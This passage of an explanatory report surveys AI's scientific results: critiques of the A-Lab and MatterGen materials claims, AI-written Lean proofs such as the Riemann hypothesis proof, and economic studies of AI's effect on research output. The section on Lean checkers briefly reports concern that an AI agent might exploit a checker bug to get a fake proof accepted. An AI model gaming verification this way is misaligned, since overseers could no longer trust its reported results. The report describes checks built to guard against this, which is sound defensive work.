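GNoME's crystals existed only as calculations, but the A-Lab made its compounds. Its robots mix and heat powders, then X-ray the product. Software interprets the X-ray pattern and changes the recipe if the attempt failed. The targets came from calculations in the Materials Project, and AI planned how to make them. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

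Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the results one by one and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The team, which included Palgrave and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, examined the 36 products that the A-Lab had classed as clear successes and found at least one problem in 35 of them:

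- In 24 cases a disordered version of the compound was already known, and nothing showed that the A-Lab had made the ordered one.
- In 18 cases the calculated X-ray pattern fitted the measured one very poorly.
- In eight cases the A-Lab had compared the product with a different structure from the one predicted.
- In three cases the ICSD already listed the compound.

Disorder misled the software in the case of Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted structure had magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would add peaks to the X-ray pattern, but those peaks are absent. The repeating unit of the product measures 4.203 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), between the 4.214 of magnesium oxide and the 4.172 of nickel oxide. If the size changes evenly with the mixture, about 26% of the metal atoms are nickel, almost exactly the proportion in the recipe. The A-Lab had mixed the ingredients correctly, but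 it produced a blend of the two oxides that chemists had already studied for years. Five other products were very probably lead compounds already reported in the 1980s and related to the pigment Naples yellow.

Leeman and colleagues reconstructed the X-ray data from published graphs, so their data were poorer than the A-Lab's, and they did not call their interpretations definitive. X-rays also barely distinguish some pairs of elements, such as tin and antimony, so in those cases the ordered compound remains possible but unproven.

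In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team said that they had re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes. The other four were inconclusive, and the team withdrew one more compound because it had been in the software's training data. That lowers the success rate from 71% to about 63%. Reviewers checked the new analysis, which still conflicts with Leeman and colleagues' view that half the fits were unusable. The team conceded the point on novelty, explaining that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials".

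The A-Lab showed that robots can plan, run and repeat a synthesis without a chemist at the bench, but its weakest step was identifying the materials it had made.

### Microsoft's MatterGen

MatterGen, which Microsoft presented in January 2025, generates crystals much as image generators make pictures. It starts from random atoms and removes the randomness step by step until a plausible crystal remains. Users can ask for a property, such as a high bulk modulus (resistance to compression). Its developers made one of its suggestions, TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The measured bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals, within 20% of the prediction.

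The compound that MatterGen's developers reported as new was already known, according to *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026). The product had tantalum and chromium mixed at random, in the same structure as an oxide first reported in 1971. That oxide was in the reference data the developers used to check for novelty. The two descriptions looked different because one is rotated by 90 degrees. The developers had acknowledged that disorder is a problem for such models, but their check missed this case.

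The older oxide has equal parts tantalum and chromium, while MatterGen's target had one part tantalum to two parts chromium. But the developers' analysis treated the atoms as motionless, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. When Juelsholt allowed for motion, the sample came out at 43% tantalum, closer to the older oxide than to the target. He cautions that someone should measure the sample again on a well-documented instrument. The older oxide is also stiffer, at 181 gigapascals, so the demonstration did not find a better material either.

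Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, tested whether AI models could generate a crystal structure that chemists had already found. Schoop's group at Princeton had made a compound of gadolinium, nickel and tin by hand, and its atoms were arranged in a pattern that no database contained, although it stacks two familiar layers. MatterGen and a similar model, DiffCSP++, both failed to generate the structure within the number of attempts allowed, even though DiffCSP++ received the crystal's symmetry as a hint. DFT rates the structure as stable, so the weak step in this example was proposing it.

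The re-check covers one family of compounds, chosen by critics of earlier AI claims. It also turned up an error in the databases used to train these models. An older experiment had assigned the wrong structure to a related compound, and the Materials Project had copied that structure to several compounds related to it.

### Against simpler methods

In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025), Nathan Szymanski and Christopher Bartel, who also co-wrote the A-Lab paper, tested whether generative models beat older methods. They had each of six methods produce 500 structures that were not in the Materials Project, then checked the structures with DFT. Two of the methods use no generative AI. Random enumeration fills known structures with random elements whose charges balance, and ion exchange swaps elements in known compounds for ones that often replace them.

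| Method | Type | Stable | Unknown type of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | Simple baseline | 9.2% | 0% |
| MatterGen | Generative model | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| CrystaLLM | Generative model | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| FTCP | Generative model | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| CDVAE | Generative model | 1.8% | 8.2% |
| Random enumeration | Simple baseline | 1.4% | 0% |

Ion exchange produced 46 stable crystals and MatterGen 15, a difference too large to be due to chance. A larger training set raised MatterGen's rate to 5.4%, still well below ion exchange's. The generative models proposed structure types that ion exchange cannot produce, but none of those was stable.

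MatterGen's developers had reported a success rate of about 38%. They counted a crystal as stable if its energy was no more than 0.1 eV per atom above that of the best competing mixture, while Szymanski and Bartel required it to be no higher than the mixture's. In the example of A₃B, the looser rule would accept the version at −0.20 eV. The looser rule is defensible because diamond is slightly less stable than graphite and lasts indefinitely. But the further a crystal's energy is above the mixture's, the less likely a laboratory is to be able to make it.

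The generative models did better when the goal was a specific property. Szymanski and Bartel sought crystals with a band gap near 3 eV. The band gap governs how a material absorbs light and conducts electricity. FTCP's crystals were within 0.5 eV of the target in 61% of cases, compared with 37% for ion exchange. But only 3.0% of FTCP's crystals were stable, compared with 15.2% from ion exchange. If stability and band gap are independent, about 2% of FTCP's crystals are both stable and near the target, compared with nearly 6% from ion exchange.

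Filtering helped more than changing the generator. When a separate neural network discarded candidates it predicted to be unstable, CrystaLLM's rate rose from 2.4% to 17.0% and FTCP's from 2.0% to 22.4%. GNoME was not part of the comparison, but it also works mainly by substitution followed by a neural filter, so the results may explain why it found so many stable crystals and so few unfamiliar ones.

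### Made, measured or sold

The table gives the record for the main projects up to December 2026.

| Project | Candidates | Made in a laboratory | Product on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | 381,000 predicted stable | 736 matches, made independently by other researchers | None known |
| A-Lab | 58 targets | 36 by the A-Lab's robots, novelty no longer claimed | None known |
| MatterGen | Many, from which its developers chose a few | One by its developers, with its stiffness measured; known since 1971 | None known |
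| Montoya and co-authors | Six targets after screening | One | None known |
| Language models tested by Discovered Materials | More than 500 | None reported | None known |

The project by Montoya and his co-authors is the clearest case of a new compound that began as an AI prediction. According to Helix (2026), a Northwestern University science magazine, the team removed predictions with rare or toxic elements, chose six of the rest to try to make, and identified one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. Ben Savitzky, a physicist who worked on the project, expects the next one to go faster. The article mentions no use for the crystal.

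GNoME and MatterGen are specialised scientific models. Discovered Materials, a start-up looking for materials that carry heat out of computer chips, has tested general-purpose frontier models. In its *Material Discovery Bench*, seven language models searched for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, and the best model found four per run that passed the computer checks. Across more than 500 such candidates, a grader judged only one recipe plausible enough to try in a laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026). The company is trying to make the candidates itself. It has a commercial interest in the results, and stronger models have come out since the test.

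No known product on sale contains a material that any of these projects first proposed. This is weak evidence against AI, because GNoME's list is only three years old and lithium cobalt oxide took 11 years to reach a commercial battery. But it does mean the public benefit so far is close to zero.

### What re-analysis cannot settle

Re-analysis is good at finding errors, duplicates and compounds that nobody could make. It can't show how valuable the best entries are, and a handful of those may account for the whole value of a list like GNoME's. If 100 of the 384,870 entries were very important materials, a random sample of ten would have about a 0.3% chance of including at least one. An expert couldn't recognise them from their structures alone either, because someone has to make a compound and measure it to learn whether it is useful.

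The critics' strongest argument is about how laboratories should spend their time. Schoop told 404 Media that chemists already know about 50,000 distinct inorganic crystals and have measured the properties of only a fraction of them. If measurement is the bottleneck, millions of extra candidates add little, and a model that predicts useful properties would be more useful than one that predicts new crystals. Current models can also be weak on properties. Generative models struggle with exotic quantum materials such as superconductors, according to the MIT AI Hardware Program (2025).

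In GNoME's favor, Cheetham and Seshadri found in earlier work that most breakthroughs came from exploring compounds that chemists already knew, so a much longer list of real compounds should improve the odds. Merchant and colleagues also used GNoME's calculations to train a fast simulator of how atoms move, and then predicted which of 623 unfamiliar compositions would conduct ions well. Errors in the list hardly affect this use, because the calculated forces in a crystal that nobody can make are still valid training data.

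No one has measured whether laboratories with such tools find useful materials faster than laboratories without them. A prominent study that reported a large gain in one company's laboratory has been withdrawn.

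## Mathematical results that a computer can check

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find and write a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. He released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof on 21 November. Establishing that it was correct took about a day, whereas chemists spent more than two years disputing what the A-Lab's robots had made.

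AI has most clearly delivered results in mathematics, and earlier than most forecasters expected. The benefit to non-mathematicians is much harder to find.

### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof spells out every step down to the axioms and rules of logic, including the steps that an ordinary published proof leaves for specialists to fill in. The proof assistant Lean checks formal proofs with a small program called the kernel. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, that users need to trust only the kernel. The proof can come from an unreliable source, such as an AI model, because the kernel rejects any step that does not follow.

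Authors can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Formal proofs used to take a great deal of work. Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and it took about 20 work-years.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of his Xena project. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Someone could write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", and the code would compile. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that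 version would be false.

A mistake that makes a formal statement false would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. It is more dangerous to make the statement easier to prove by mistake. For example, if one of its conditions can never hold, the theorem applies to nothing, but Lean will still accept a proof of it.

Buzzard sets out four checks for AI-written proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities applied them to Alpöge's:

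1. The formal statement has to match the theorem. Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found an exact match.
4. The proof has to be valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

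Running several checkers matters because any one of them can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent would exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless asked to. He responded with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if set theory is sound. It was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

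Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem is harder when Mathlib lacks the concepts. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries. The definitions take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. If one definition had described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the statement would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition that admitted too many groups would only weaken the theorem, which could still be proved, so a human reader would have to notice the error.

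### The main results of 2026

Some of the year's best-known results are new theorems. Others are formal proofs of theorems that people had already proved.

| Result | Month | Who | New theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September | Anthropic | No, proved by 1995 |
| Breakdown of fluid flow under an outside force (Navier–Stokes equations) | September | OpenAI | Yes |
| Unique games conjecture, on the limits of approximate optimisation | October | OpenAI | Yes |
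| Classification of finite simple groups | October | Axiom Math | No |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Alpöge with Claude | Yes |
| Invariant subspace problem | December | Anthropic | Yes |

All six results have formal proofs. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* counts the Navier–Stokes result as settling one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

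The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if he was right, mathematicians have the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶, and the hypothesis limits the error in the standard estimate to the order of 100 million. A weaker result that OpenAI's model proved in October would limit it only to the order of 100 trillion. Alpöge's proof also covers primes in regular sequences, such as those that end in 7.

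Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. People are taking longer to understand the proof. By 22 November Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he wrote with help from AI, ran to 265 pages and still relied on 13 statements that it did not fully prove.

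AI did not find the proof alone. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that AI could not have done so, because Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months. Alpöge agrees that he steered the approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus also called a 250,000-page proof hardly elegant, but Alpöge later said that the figure was a joke (Le Fil IA, 2026, *« C’était une blague »*).

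Other results needed less guidance. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt to one AI agent. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page solution of the invariant subspace problem, signed by Claude. According to the Spanish-language publication *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

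The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which generalise matrices to infinite-dimensional spaces. Every square matrix of complex numbers larger than one by one maps some smaller space, such as a line through the origin, into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space, the most familiar kind of infinite-dimensional space, also maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. The paper constructs an operator that has no such subspace, so the answer is no.

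Formal proofs of old theorems matter because they show that AI can now check thousands of pages of research literature. Anthropic's agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and it runs to more than 13.4 million lines. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that the formal proof adds essentially nothing to mathematics, because he was already 99.9% sure that the existing proof was sound. Axiom's agents took 24 days to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof takes up about 15,000 pages, and the company reported finding errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

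### How often AI succeeds

Lists of famous successes leave out the failed attempts. When OpenAI released a large set of results on 6 October 2026, it also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which gives a success rate.

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The 722 manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them, about 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, a very high rate for problems that specialists had left open.

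The rate depends on the choice of problems and the effort spent on each. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied a rate of 45%. In October the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro-level computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this much computing costs $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the whole set of 4,000 cost between $0.4 million and $4 million. Insilico reports spending $2.6 million to bring one drug candidate to its first safety tests.

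Errors in the manuscripts show why formal checking is useful. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error. It invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three came with Lean code. By 10 October, another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for frontier research.

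About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but having code does not guarantee that a paper's main theorem is right. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the main theorem. One paper, for example, contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically run Buzzard's checks on the whole release, although he saw no reason to expect failures.

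#### The Erdős claim of 2025

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists those problems, explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. The site marked a problem as "open" when Bloom knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post.

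Finding forgotten papers is useful. The mistake was about whether the results were new, not whether they were correct, so a formal proof would not have prevented it. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it is new. The A-Lab's developers made a similar mistake. The risk of such a mistake is small for famous problems like the Riemann hypothesis, because specialists would know of an earlier proof, but larger for a release of hundreds of obscure results.

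In May 2026, seven months after Weil's post, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes the disproof.

### What forecasters expected

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a program that could write Lean proofs for some high-school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad (*Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, 2022). That month Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk, estimated the chance that an AI would reach the Olympiad's gold-medal standard by 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

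The Riemann hypothesis result came much further ahead of forecasts. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. He added that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This was his answer to the objection that AI solves whichever famous problems happen to suit it and people then treat those as milestones.

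Formal proofs also arrived earlier than expected. Buzzard had £1 million and five years to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, and Anthropic's agents proved the whole theorem in 11 days. In his introduction to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), Buzzard wrote that in 2024 he would probably not have believed a description of the field in 2026. Hales notes that the computer scientist Josef Urban wrote in January 2026 that automatic formalisation "may become quite easy and ubiquitous in 2026", a forecast that was about right. At the time the technology was improving quickly but still needed help. In a project on the prime number theorem, finished in September 2025, people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck.

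OpenAI says its own mathematicians did not foresee the pace of progress either. AI forecasts have erred in both directions, since forecasters were too cautious about mathematics and Hassabis was too optimistic about Isomorphic's first clinical trial.

### Why mathematics moved first

Unlike testing a drug, checking a proof is quick and cheap, and the answer is final. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times while a computer discards the failures, and developers can use the results of the checks to train the next model. A failed attempt costs perhaps a few hundred dollars and harms nobody, whereas a drug can go through ten years of human trials before it fails. Nearly all the work happens on a computer, so it rarely has to wait for laboratories or patients.

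Materials science has only part of this advantage, because a DFT calculation is quick and needs fairly little computing but does not settle whether anyone can make the crystal. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, AI's prospects in any other field depend mainly on how closely that field's tests resemble a Lean check. Tests of software and chip designs come fairly close, but tests of whether a drug prolongs life do not, and faster reasoning does not by itself change that.

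Unlike the developers of zasocitinib and GNoME, OpenAI and Anthropic got their mathematical results from general-purpose frontier models. A halt to frontier models in 2025 would therefore have delayed most of the new theorems in the table. Nobody knows by how long, since people might have needed anywhere from a few years to a century to prove them.

### From a theorem to a use

A theorem usually helps people outside mathematics only after several more steps. Other researchers have to understand the idea, someone has to see that it solves a practical problem, and engineers have to build something better than what already exists. Each step can fail or take decades. Cryptographers first used Euler's theorem for encryption more than 200 years after he proved it.

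A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has little direct use in encryption, even though encryption relies on large prime numbers. Computers usually find these primes with the Miller–Rabin test, which uses random numbers to look for evidence that a candidate is not prime. Each round misses a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so after 64 rounds the chance of error is below one in 10³⁸. The generalised hypothesis allows a version of the test with no chance of error, but nobody will notice the difference. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of OpenAI's weaker October result as "none" for the same reason. Engineers could also rely on the hypothesis before anyone had proved it, so a proof only gives them more confidence.

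Another October result concerns the Fourier transform, a calculation that underlies digital audio, images and radio. The standard fast method for n numbers takes a number of steps proportional to n log n. OpenAI's model proved that fewer are enough. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new count as roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion numbers, if everything else were equal, that would save about one step in three trillion. The result matters because it breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s, not for its practical use.

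Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he thinks this is the wrong test. He has no doubt that once mathematicians understand the new ideas in the 372 problems, they will use them to do new things, some of practical value. The history of mathematics gives him good reason to be optimistic about the collection as a whole, though not about any particular theorem or date. OpenAI says that mathematical discoveries "may result in a wide range of applications", but does not say when.

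Many mathematicians would reject the demand for applications. They think knowing why the primes behave as they do is valuable in itself, like knowing how the universe began. On this view, AI delivered a very large and immediate benefit in 2026. But most of the value lies in understanding, and a computer's confirmation that a proof is correct provides little of that. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on the blog Persiflage, the number theorist Frank Calegari called the Riemann proof "Amazing!" and also wrote that he keeps telling students that the goal is understanding, not being first to prove something.

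Aaronson reported that almost nobody had yet understood any of the October proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, has worked towards the unique games conjecture for most of her career. She thought the paper was too badly written for anyone to read without AI help, but she also expected to learn a lot from it. OpenAI plans to fund workshops on understanding its major results. Human understanding now limits both the practical and the intellectual benefits of the proofs, unless people are content to let AI models understand and apply them too.

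Mathematicians who value solving problems also lose something when an AI solves theirs. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson replies that open problems belong to anyone who wants to try them, and that the group has not explained why holding back would serve the public and not just mathematicians' careers. His reply is strong on the public interest, but the mathematicians' losses still matter if the main benefit of mathematics is knowledge and the pleasure of finding it.

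#### Uses that are closer

Formal checking may help people sooner than the theorems do. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck": no researcher can personally check every result that their work depends on. AI can now do much of that checking. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor has published instructions that let anyone with a subscription to a frontier model check their own papers. Buzzard expects formal checking to make reviewing far less painful and reveal hidden assumptions in published proofs. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, warn that a rushed attempt to formalise everything would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

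The same technique works on software, where a proof covers every possible input, not just the ones someone tested. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that the new version was correct. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes that this "was not expected to be possible yet". The proof covers the Lean version, so users benefit only if they adopt it in place of the original C version.

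In April 2026, de Moura and others announced a more ambitious project to verify both the Signal protocol, which protects the messages of more than 100 million people, and the code that Signal runs. If it succeeds, those users would be safer from some kinds of attack without having to change anything. The proof would still depend on a correct definition of "secure", and it would not protect a phone that a thief has already unlocked.

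## Whether science as a whole is moving faster

Rentosertib, GNoME's crystals and the Riemann proof are individual results, and a field can produce more such results without moving faster overall. Economists study whether AI has sped up science by comparing large groups of researchers with and without an AI tool.

To estimate how much a new tool increases scientific output, economists use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in output among laboratories that got the tool with the change among similar laboratories that didn't. If the first group went from 10 papers a year to 15 while the second went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is the difference between the two gains, or three papers a year. Comparing only the years before and after the tool arrived would credit it with growth that would have happened anyway, because researchers publish more papers almost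 every year. Comparing only users with non-users would credit it with the early users' talent or money, because they are often already ahead of their peers. The method assumes that both groups' output would have grown by the same amount without the tool.

An event study tests that assumption by making the same comparison for each year before and after the tool arrived. If the gap was already widening before then, something else was causing it. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) used this method to test whether AlphaFold led structural biologists, who study the shapes of proteins, to work with computer scientists more often. Before AlphaFold, the groups being compared moved roughly in parallel. The effect was indistinguishable from chance in 2020, probably because papers take time to appear, and it shrank between 2022 and 2024. The researchers think easier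 software let biologists manage without computer scientists, so a shrinking effect can mean that a tool has become ordinary, even if people still use it.

### AlphaFold

Working out a protein's shape used to take months or years of experiments. In July 2021 Google DeepMind put predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins in a free database. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the release as one of the most clearly defined AI shocks to any field. Everyone got the predictions at once, so economists measuring the effect don't have to worry that the better laboratories got them first.

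*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that laboratories determine protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before AlphaFold. AlphaFold could have lowered that rate by making some experiments unnecessary, or raised it by making others easier, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure rose by 15–40%. Hill and Stein saw no sign yet of a rise in early drug development.

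The 15–40% figure is the best evidence that an AI tool has changed what a whole field does. It is less clear how much of it is extra science. The natural comparison is with proteins whose shapes laboratories already knew, because a prediction adds little for those. But some researchers may have moved from those proteins to ones whose shapes were unknown. The table gives two invented cases that would look the same in this comparison.

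| | Papers before | Papers after, if AlphaFold adds new work | Papers after, if researchers only switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins without a known structure | 100 | 125 | 111 |
| Proteins with a known structure | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Measured effect | – | 25% | 25% |
| Change in total papers | – | +12.5% | 0% |

Switching can still be valuable, since biologists have long concentrated on a few familiar proteins. But it redirects research, so multiplying the 25% by the value of biology would overstate the gain.

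Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group that studies innovation policy, analysed 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. It compared work linked to AlphaFold 2 with two baselines, ordinary structural biology and other major advances in the field at the time. Google DeepMind (2025) cites the study's most favourable results. Researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures, and clinical articles were twice as likely to cite research linked to it as to cite typical structural biology.

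Work that uses any important new method tends to attract more citations than typical work, so the comparison with other major advances is the fairer test of what AI added. After making both comparisons, Innovation Growth Lab described the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research as "only a moderate and mixed impact". Google DeepMind supported the study, but Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the method and the report.

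The 40% rise among AlphaFold users and Hill and Stein's nearly flat total can both be right. If those users submitted a tenth of all new structures, a 40% increase in their submissions would raise the total by only 4%. The laboratories that adopted AlphaFold may also have been expanding already.

Cryo-electron microscopy, in which researchers freeze proteins and image them with a beam of electrons, came out of academic work on instruments. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which covers structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025, specialists credit it with changing experimental practice across the whole field, but say that AlphaFold's early impact fell mostly on computational researchers. Even a tool that wins its developers a Nobel Prize, as AlphaFold did in 2024, can take years to change how most people in its field work.

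### Researchers who use AI

Each scientist chose whether and when to use a language model. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues compared scientists who began drafting papers with these models with similar scientists who did not, before and after the change. They used 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from three repositories. Output rose among those who adopted the models by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background.

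Some of that gain is surely real, especially for people who find it hard to write in English. But the upper figure, 89.3% more papers, is difficult to explain by faster writing alone, because a scientist working the same hours would have to spend 47% less time on each paper. Producing 23.7% more papers requires a saving of 19%, which seems plausible for drafting and editing. A larger rise suggests that AI is also doing part of the research, or that scientists are putting less into each paper. Scientists may also start using a language model because they have decided to publish more, in which case some of the increase would be wrongly attributed to the model.

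Kusumegi and colleagues also examined 28,000 peer review reports and found that elaborate writing, once associated with better papers, is now associated with worse ones. Editors and reviewers have therefore lost a quick but crude way to decide which papers deserve a careful reading.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise research that used AI and ran it over 41.3 million papers. The model scored 0.875 against expert labels, where 1 would mean that it missed no AI papers and flagged no others by mistake. According to the University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But AI adoption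 was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics that scientists studied and a 22% fall in engagement between scientists.

The threefold gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because it compares people who differ in many other ways, including funding and number of students. The narrowing is small but matters more for claims about science as a whole, because AI's promised benefit is to open up new areas. One likely cause is that AI works best where there is already a lot of data, so researchers who use it gather in the same areas. *AI in Science*, written by economists, makes the related argument that AI's returns differ between data-rich biology and parts of physics that offer few anomalies to learn from.

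### The materials study that MIT disowned

For about six months, the most striking figure in this literature came from a single company. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper posted in November 2024 by an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a US company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams with the tool found 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it. *Nature* covered the paper, and economists discussed it widely before any journal had accepted it.

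On 16 May 2025 MIT disowned a student's paper claiming that AI boosts scientific discovery. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists whom the student had thanked in a footnote, had taken their doubts to the university, which held a confidential review that February. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, the two economists say they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked the preprint server and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where the student had submitted the paper, to withdraw it. NDTV's *MIT Retracts Popular Study Claiming AI Boosts Scientific Discoveries* reports that the student had not yet asked the server to withdraw it. Privacy rules prevent MIT from publishing what the review found, so outsiders don't know exactly what went wrong.

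If the data had been sound, this study would have been better evidence than anything on AlphaFold or language models, because it followed a tool from the laboratory to patents and products. But the company was anonymous, so readers could not check its records, whereas anyone can download the public protein structures behind the AlphaFold studies and repeat the analysis. The size of the reported effect might also have prompted more doubt, given how hard it was to establish whether the A-Lab's materials were new.

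MIT disowned the 44% figure without replacing it with a smaller one. Estimates of AI's benefits should leave it out, because a disowned result is not evidence of either a large or a small effect. Its wide circulation also suggests that many people wanted a single number to settle the matter.

### Why paper counts mislead

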